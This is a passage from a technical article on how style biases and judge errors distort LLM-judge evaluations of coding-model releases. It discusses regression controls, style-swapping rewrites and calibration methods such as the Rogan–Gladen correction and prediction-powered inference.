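A regression can remove only the effects of features that someone has counted. When LMSYS controlled for formatting alone in 2024, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, but it fell to 0.031 when length was included too. Answers with many lists tend to be long, so the first coefficient had included some of the effect of length. The effect of a missing feature can also be included in the models' estimated strengths, where it looks like capability. This is a serious problem for code. Comments, logging and error handling didn't explain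 the offset that Faros found in its judge, so a regression on those features would probably have left most of the offset in place.

The regression also fails if a feature appears in all of the new release's code and none of the old release's. Suppose every new solution has a documentation line, no old solution does, and the new release wins 64% of the time. A strength lead of 0.575 with no style effect fits this result perfectly, but so does a lead of 0.335 with a style effect of 0.24, or no lead with a style effect of 0.575. More comparisons between the two releases wouldn't help, because the style difference is the same every time.

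To separate style from capability, the evaluator needs some solutions from the old model that have a stylistic feature, such as documentation, or some from the new model that lack it. Other models that use the feature only some of the time can also help, if the judge treats the feature the same way in every model's code. Even then, a model may add documentation mainly when a task is complicated, and the regression could attribute an effect of the task to the documentation.

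The opposite problem is over-adjustment, which removes real progress along with the style. Suppose the newer release's functions are longer because they handle empty lists, and the judge prefers them because they work. Longer code then tends to win, so the length coefficient includes the effect of the bug fix. If that effect accounts for the whole 0.24 in the earlier example, the correct win rate is 64%, not the adjusted 58%. LMSYS gives a similar example from chat, where explaining the reasoning step by step can make an answer both longer and better.

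Scale AI's control for loading time may over-adjust. Controlling for loading time alone moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1, which is the same model with more time to reason, from second place to seventh. The thinking versions of Claude models did better than the ordinary versions on hard prompts. If the extra time improved the answers, the control penalises the model for the cause of its improvement. Scale AI's alternative explanation for the success of slower answers is that users may associate a longer wait with a better answer.

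For code, running tests can reduce over-adjustment. If the evaluator estimates the style coefficients only from pairs where both solutions pass all the tests, a longer solution's win can't be due to fixing a bug that the tests catch. The coefficients may still reflect useful aspects of code quality, such as clearer names.

### How much of users' gain came from better models?

Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, used votes from the same website to divide a year of progress between capability and style. The study, a preliminary draft, has three steps:

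1. From about 85,000 votes, estimate how much users value a model's capabilities (its benchmark scores, context window and use of reasoning) and the features of its answers.
2. Calculate how much value users would get from the models on offer in July 2024 and in July 2025, if they chose the best model for each prompt.
3. Repeat the 2025 calculation with the features of the answers held at their 2024 averages. Caoui attributes the gain that remains to "model intelligence".

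| Prompts | 2024 models | 2025 models, 2024 style | 2025 models | Share due to intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.60 | 5.66 | 6.35 | 61% |
| Coding | 4.20 | 5.24 | 5.66 | 71% |

If users instead stay with one company for everything, the shares are 58% overall and 68% for coding. The rest comes from changes in length, formatting, readability and tone. Between the two years, the average answer in the data grew from 563 to 995 tokens and from 6 to 18 bold passages, and the share of answers with a table rose from 2% to 10%.

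We shouldn't read the 71% as the share of progress due to capability, though, because it also includes the effect of having more models to choose from. The study's 2024 list has 11 models and its 2025 list has 22. The value of a set of models is the logarithm of a sum with one term for each model:

value = ln(exp(v₁) + exp(v₂) + …) + a constant.

If the 2025 market had offered two identical copies of each 2024 model, the sum would have doubled and the value would have risen by ln 2 = 0.69, even though no model had improved. That is two-thirds of the 1.04 that Caoui attributes to intelligence in coding. Subtracting 0.69 from both the total and the intelligence part leaves a total gain of 0.77, of which intelligence accounts for 0.35, or about 45%. This rough calculation shows how much the headline share depends on counting extra choice as intelligence.

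Caoui counts length as style but acknowledges that longer answers may be more complete and accurate, which would make the intelligence share too low. The draft refers to a check that treats length as intelligence, but the appendix that should contain it is empty. Any style feature that Caoui didn't measure is counted as intelligence, which could make the share too high. The study measures people's preferences in chat, so its figures don't show how an LLM judge would respond to patches in a large project.

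### Swapping the styles of two releases

Controlled rewriting creates the combinations that a regression may lack, namely old code in the new style and new code in the old style. It has four steps:

1. Collect both releases' solutions to the same tasks, including solutions that fail.
2. Have another model rewrite each solution in the other release's style, using samples of that release's code as a guide.
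3. Run the tests on the originals and the rewrites. If a rewrite gives different results from its original, correct it or leave the task out of the comparison.
4. Have the judge score all four versions without telling it who wrote them or which are rewrites.

The table gives invented acceptance rates.

| | Old style | New style |
|---|---|---|
| Old release's code | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| New release's code | 0.60 | 0.70 |

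The score rises by 0.20 between the two releases. Changing the style first adds 0.08 (from 0.50 to 0.58), and changing the code then adds 0.12 (from 0.58 to 0.70). In the other order, changing the code adds 0.10 and changing the style adds 0.10. The results differ because the new style raises the score of the new release's code slightly more than that of the old release's code. Neither order is more correct, so we can average them. Style then accounts for 0.09 of the rise and capability for 0.11.

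Caoui's calculation uses only one order, changing the models first and the style second. The opposite order could have given a different share.

This design avoids much of the over-adjustment in a regression. If the newer release's function is longer because it handles an empty list, the rewritten version has to handle the empty list too. The evaluator also doesn't have to list every relevant feature in advance, although the rewriting model can only change the ones it detects.

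### Checking the rewriting

The rewriting model has its own style. It might tidy the layout of all the code it rewrites, and the judge might reward that. To measure this effect, the evaluator should also have the rewriting model rewrite each release's code in that release's own style, and have the judge score those versions too.

Suppose the old release's code scores 0.54 after such a rewrite, up from 0.50, while the new release's code stays at 0.70. We can now compare rewrites only with other rewrites:

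- **Style:** 0.58 − 0.54 = 0.04 for the old code and 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10 for the new code, an average of 0.07.
- **Capability:** 0.60 − 0.54 = 0.06 in the old style and 0.70 − 0.58 = 0.12 in the new style, an average of 0.09.

These add up to 0.16, so 0.04 of the original rise remains. The remainder comes from something the rewriting model changed in the old code without changing its test results, such as messy spacing, so it probably belongs with style or code quality. Without the control, half of it would have counted as capability.

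The rewriting model should preferably be unrelated to both releases and to the judge, whose self-preference could otherwise raise the score of every rewrite.

Two versions of a program can pass the same tests and still behave differently. A rewrite of `median` could start sorting the caller's list in place and still pass the three tests from the first example. If the original code is failing, the rewriting model might fix part of the bug without making any more tests pass, so it is better to compare the programs' outputs on many inputs. Changing names and comments is fairly safe. Changing how a program divides its work between functions is riskier, but leaving out such changes would mean missing the kind of structural preference that Faros suspects.

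The number of tasks also affects how precisely the effect of style can be measured. Suppose the new style turns 14% of the verdicts on the old release's code from rejections into acceptances, and 6% from acceptances into rejections. The net effect is the 8 points in the table, with a standard error of about 4.4 points for 100 tasks and 2.2 points for 400. With 100 tasks, the effect would be barely distinguishable from zero.

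Some style is part of code quality, so even a precisely measured style effect isn't necessarily bias. Maintainers could compare the two versions of the code without knowing which is the original. If they prefer the new style about as often as the judge does, much of the 0.09 is probably an improvement in code quality.

### Combining the two methods

Rewriting everything may be too expensive for a leaderboard with dozens of models, but a small experiment can estimate the style effect for use in a regression. Suppose the judge compares old solutions with rewrites of the same solutions in the new style, and picks the rewrite 56% of the time. The style effect, in log-odds, is ln(0.56 / 0.44) = 0.24. The evaluator can subtract this from the newer release's lead of 0.575, as in the first example, without inferring the effect from differences between the models. This assumes that the style has the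 same effect on other code, so the new release's code is worth testing too. LMSYS planned randomised trials because its regression couldn't rule out that length and quality rise together.

Prompting each release to write in the other's style takes less work than rewriting existing solutions, and resembles how Dubois and colleagues varied the length of answers. But the model has to solve the task again, and its new solution may be better or worse. The evaluator would therefore have to compare test results as well as judge scores, and couldn't match each solution with a version that behaves identically.

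The rewriting experiments described earlier used parts of the four-version design, but they measured how a judge reacts to particular changes, not how much of the difference between two releases comes from style.

*The Stylistic Blind Spot*, presented at the software engineering conference FSE in July 2026, also varies coding style, but in the benchmark's tasks rather than in the solutions that a judge reads. Its tool, BenchPrism, automatically rewrites a benchmark in different coding styles, and the researchers then test coding models on the resulting versions. Changes in measured performance ranged from a 14.92% drop to a 7.51% rise, and some models changed places in the ranking. A benchmark written in one style could therefore favour releases suited to that style. Swapping the style of finished solutions wouldn't reveal this, because the models would already have done the tasks in the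 benchmark's original style.

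## How can a small tested sample correct the trend?

Calibration measures the judge's total error, while regression and rewriting estimate how much a coding style affects the judge's verdicts. The evaluator runs the tests on a random sample of tasks, compares the results with the judge's verdicts, and uses the comparison to correct the average for all tasks. This removes error whatever its cause, such as comments or subtle bugs, so it can correct a trend, but it doesn't show how much of the error came from style.

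Calibration is useful for benchmarks where running every test costs too much. Suppose a benchmark has 2,000 old tasks, and the evaluator can afford to rebuild the software environments for only 100. The judge grades all 2,000 solutions from each release, and the tests check the solutions to those 100 tasks.

### Working back from the judge's errors

The accept-rate formula gives the apparent pass rate a that results from a true pass rate p, a true-accept rate s and a false-accept rate f. Solving it for p gives

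p = (a − f) / (s − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges.

Suppose 40 of the old release's 100 tested solutions work. The judge accepted 36 of those 40 and 12 of the 60 that fail, so s is 0.9 and f is 0.2. If it accepted 48% of all 2,000 solutions, the corrected pass rate is (0.48 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.40.

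The correction divides by s − f, so it magnifies errors when the judge is weak. If s − f is only 0.1, a one-point error in the apparent pass rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected one.

### Each release needs its own sample

In the earlier case, two releases both solve 40% of the tasks, but the judge's false-accept rate rises from 0.20 for the old release to 0.35 for the new one. The table compares two ways of correcting the scores.

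| | Old release | New release | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent pass rate | 0.48 | 0.57 | 9 points |
| Both corrected with the old release's f | 0.40 | 0.53 | 13 points |
| Each corrected with its own f | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 points |

An evaluator who reuses the old error rates ends up with a larger false gain than one who corrects nothing. With shared error rates, the correction simply divides the raw gain by s − f, and 9 / 0.7 is about 13. That is the right thing to do when the judge is equally strict with both releases, because its errors have shrunk the real gain by the same factor. But the division also enlarges any gain that isn't real. Fiedler derives the resulting error in the new release's corrected pass rate:

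error = [p·(s_new − s_old) + (1 − p)·(f_new − f_old)] / (s_old − f_old).

Reusing error rates from one tested sample saves work, but they may not hold for every later release. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction stays valid when the pass rate changes, as long as s and f don't. They also warn that response length and style, which can differ between model generations, could change how the judge behaves.

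One proposed correction is to measure the judge's error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correct each group and then combine the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also allows error rates to vary between groups of outputs. Grouping solves the problem only if the evaluator groups the code by the feature that biases the judge, and in Faros' case nobody has identified that feature.

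On the biology questions, Mistral Large's raw verdicts wrongly put Gemma 3 behind Qwen 2.5 by 12.7 points. Fiedler treated Qwen as an older model with known results and used the judge's error rates on Qwen to correct both models' scores. This widened the false gap to 33 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49 points. On the mathematics questions, where s − f differed less between the two models, the same method still nearly doubled the false gap, from 4.6 to 8.9 points.

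The same risk arises when the code in the sample comes from a different kind of source than the code being measured. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) used a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade how LLMs combine clashing edits to the same code. To calibrate the judge, the researchers compared its verdicts with people's on 292 results from merge tools. The judge accepted none of the bad results and 64.6% of the good ones, so they treated its scores for LLMs as conservative lower bounds. The scores are lower bounds only if the judge is as strict with LLMs' code as with the tools' code. Among 20 cases from a separate blind sample, four results were bad, and a version of the judge accepted two of them.

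A scorer can be accurate overall and still have different error rates across the things being compared. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) compared prompts instead of models. Six models answered questions about invented cities, films and scientists under different prompts, and an automatic scorer counted the unsupported claims. Across 288 responses, the scorer had an F1 of 0.916, where 1 is perfect, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% for one prompt to 33.3% for another.

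With only 48 responses per prompt, those differences could be due to chance. Crayton's check of 300 matched cases is stronger evidence. For one pair of prompts, the gap was 9.3 points according to the scorer but 2.3 points according to the reference labels.

For code, giving each release its own tested sample may take less work than it seems. Rebuilding an old project often takes the most work, and the evaluator can then use the rebuilt project to test every release's solution to that task. The tested sample is also still useful if the judge changes. The new judge regrades the stored solutions, and the evaluator calculates its error rates from the existing test results. Both judges' corrected scores then estimate the same true pass rate.

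### Adding the average error back

A second method doesn't need s and f at all:

corrected pass rate = mean judge score on all tasks + mean of (test result − judge score) on the tested tasks.

Suppose the judge accepts 57% of the new release's 2,000 solutions. Of the 100 solutions in the tested sample, it accepts 59, but only 43 pass the tests. The judge's score on the sample is 16 points too high, so the corrected pass rate is 57 − 16 = 41%.

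This difference estimator is the basic form of prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023 to combine a few true results with many easily obtained predictions. The estimator also works with judges that give a probability instead of a yes or no.

The difference estimator needs a new sample for each release even if the judge's strictness never changes, because the judge's error also depends on the true pass rate. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.2, the judge overstates a pass rate of 40% by 8 points but a pass rate of 60% by only 2. Subtracting the earlier release's 8 points from the better release's score of 62% would give 54%, understating its progress by 6 points.

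A later version, PPI++, lets the evaluator choose how much weight λ to give the judge:

corrected pass rate = tested pass rate + λ × (judge's mean on all tasks − judge's mean on tested tasks).

The formula is the difference estimator when λ = 1 and doesn't use the judge at all when λ = 0. The best λ falls towards zero as the judge gets worse. Fiedler shows that the Rogan–Gladen correction is the same formula with λ = 1/(s − f), which gives worse judges more weight. This explains why *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* found that PPI's advantage was largest when the judge was close to guessing.

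In Fiedler's biology comparison, the Rogan–Gladen correction with separate error rates for each model put Gemma 3 behind by 0.2 points, but the interval was too wide to be useful, from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of the actual 4.8, and its interval (5.9 to 23.7) missed the true value. Fiedler used a single random split of the questions, so an unlucky sample may explain the miss. On the mathematics questions, PPI++ came within about a point of the true difference.

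### How many tasks to test

Suppose the judge disagrees with the tests on 25% of solutions, and its false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. This rate is realistic for an older judge, since GPT-4o disagreed with the tests on about 26% of the unaltered Python solutions in the experiment by Moon and colleagues. Even a newer judge can do worse on subjective questions. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matched people's preferences in 68% of about 55,000 chatbot comparisons.

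On each tested task, the test result minus the verdict is then 1, −1 or 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average over n tasks has a standard error of 0.5/√n. The difference between two releases with separate samples has a standard error √2 times as large.

| Tested tasks per release | Standard error for each release | Standard error for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 7.1 points |
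| 400 | 2.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 800 | 1.8 points | 2.5 points |

These figures include only the uncertainty from the correction, and they assume that the sample is a small part of the benchmark. A gain has to be about twice its standard error to be distinguished from chance. With 100 tested tasks per release, the gain would have to be about 14 points. Detecting a five-point gain would take 800 tested tasks per release, but SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks in total.

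Testing both releases on the same tasks usually helps, because the judge may make similar mistakes on both solutions. With 100 tasks, a correlation of 0.5 between its errors on the two releases reduces the standard error of the difference from 7.1 to 5.0 points.

In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labelled answers are enough for a confidence interval less than 10 points wide. The judge in that example accepts 30% of all answers and 30% of wrong ones, so the corrected pass rate is zero, and the interval is short partly because it can't extend below zero. For the same judge and a model with a 50% pass rate, their formula gives an interval about 18 points wide.

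Crayton's correction used only 48 labelled responses per prompt. It reduced the apparent gap between two prompts from 11.3 points to 3.2, while the gap in the reference labels was 7.0. The 95% interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points, so it was unclear from the corrected gap which prompt produced more unsupported claims.

Checking whether the judge has become more lenient takes a large sample too. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in false-positive rates, at levels around 20–30%, takes about 292 negative cases per group. For a coding judge, these are failing solutions, so a release that solves 40% of its tasks would need nearly 500 tested tasks. Finding no significant change in the false-positive rate in a smaller sample therefore doesn't justify using the same error rates for different releases.

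### How much testing can a judge save?

An evaluator with 100 tested solutions could also ignore the judge and report the pass rate of those solutions. At a true pass rate of 40%, this estimate has a standard error of 4.9 points. The difference estimator in the example with 25% disagreement has a standard error of 5.0 points, so using the judge's verdicts on the other 1,900 tasks doesn't make the estimate more precise.

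The judge is more useful in the example where f rises from 0.20 to 0.35, but the benefit depends on the method. The table gives standard errors in points for 100 tested tasks per release, assuming separate samples and very many judged tasks.

| Method | Old release | New release | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 4.9 | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.2 | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| Difference estimator | 3.9 | 4.7 | 6.1 |
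| PPI++ with the best λ | 3.6 | 4.1 | 5.4 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise here than ignoring the judge's verdicts and using only the tested sample. Lee and colleagues found that, for a judge equally accurate on working and failing solutions, the correction is more precise only if that accuracy is at least about 85%, and higher still for models with very high or very low pass rates. They tested seven judges on human votes from Chatbot Arena, and none met this condition, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, so whether the correction improves precision depends on the task as well as the judge.

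No correction can do much better than PPI++. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that it is the most precise unbiased method when scores are yes or no, the tested tasks are a random sample, and the method uses no other information about the tasks. Its benefit depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the true results. However many solutions the judge grades, n tested tasks are worth at most

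n / (1 − ρ²)

tested tasks without a judge. In the table's example, 100 tested tasks are worth up to 189 for the old release and 142 for the new one. With 25% balanced disagreement and a pass rate of 40%, they are worth about 130.

Their main theorem covers new models that may be better than the judge. If the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the model it grades, ρ² is at most 0.5 and the judge can at most double the effective number of tests. For a model that solves 80% of its tasks, the theorem applies to every judge with accuracy between 50% and 80%. A judge that accepted every solution would also be right 80% of the time, but its verdicts would contain no information about which solutions work.

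The theorem doesn't cover a model that solves 40% of its tasks and a judge that is right 75% of the time, but the first formula still applies. At that pass rate, a judge with balanced errors can halve the testing only if it disagrees with the tests on at most 14% of solutions. To replace 90% of the testing, it can disagree on at most 2.5%.

Dorner and colleagues then measured the correlation on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and on MT-Bench. With yes-or-no verdicts, the benefit stayed below a factor of two, except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting a judge give probabilities increased the benefit, but it still stayed below a factor of two for models better than the judge or only slightly worse.

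These judges date from 2024. Today's judges are more accurate, but so are the models they grade. A larger saving is possible when judging a solution is much easier than producing one. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could give a saving of up to a factor of four. This may not be common for code, where judges often miss bugs in solutions by strong models.

Extra verdicts from a lenient judge are worth especially little. *The RAT* (2026), which evaluates systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, added GPT-4o-mini's verdicts to 200 human-labelled samples. The judge had a high false-accept rate, and the researchers concluded that even large numbers of its verdicts couldn't replace a modest amount of human labelling.

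An evaluator who has tested a random sample should publish the sample's pass rates as well as the corrected scores. If the two trends differ by more than their margins of error allow, the sample probably wasn't random or the correction used error rates from another release.

### Tasks that the sample doesn't represent

A correction applies only to tasks like the ones in the sample. Suppose only 800 of the 2,000 old tasks can still run, and the evaluator draws the sample from those. If the judge overstates the pass rate by 5 points on these tasks and by 20 points on the other 1,200, it overstates the overall rate by 14 points. The correction removes 5 of those points and leaves 9. Testing more of the 800 tasks wouldn't reveal the remaining error.

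It is better to draw the sample from all 2,000 tasks first and then try to rebuild the tasks drawn. If the evaluator can't rebuild 10 of 100, they can calculate the result twice, once as if all ten solutions passed and once as if all ten failed. This gives a range 10 percentage points wide for each release, which reflects the uncertainty from the missing tests but may be too wide to establish a trend.

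Testing the cases that look hardest causes a similar error. In Crayton's study, 96% of the scorer's positive labels for one prompt were correct in a balanced sample, but only 67% were correct in a sample with many difficult cases. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most PPI methods for AI evaluation assume random sampling or another fixed plan. An evaluator who tests more tasks whenever two releases look close needs one of the newer methods that allow for such adaptive sampling.

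### When the reference is wrong

Calibration moves the judge's scores towards the test results, even where the tests are flawed. If the tests wrongly reject a tenth of working solutions, a release that solves 50% of its tasks gets a corrected score of about 45%. A judge that rightly accepted those solutions would look too lenient, and the correction would wrongly lower its scores. Solutions that a model reproduces from its training data also pass the tests, so they count as progress in the corrected trend.

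Maintainers' decisions can serve as the reference instead, which would calibrate the judge for code quality as well as behaviour. But reviewers disagree with each other, and a small gain may depend on a few of their decisions. Crayton's reference labels came from an LLM, and a second LLM disagreed with 4.75% of them. Changing seven of the 600 labels behind the 2.3-point gap would have erased the gap.
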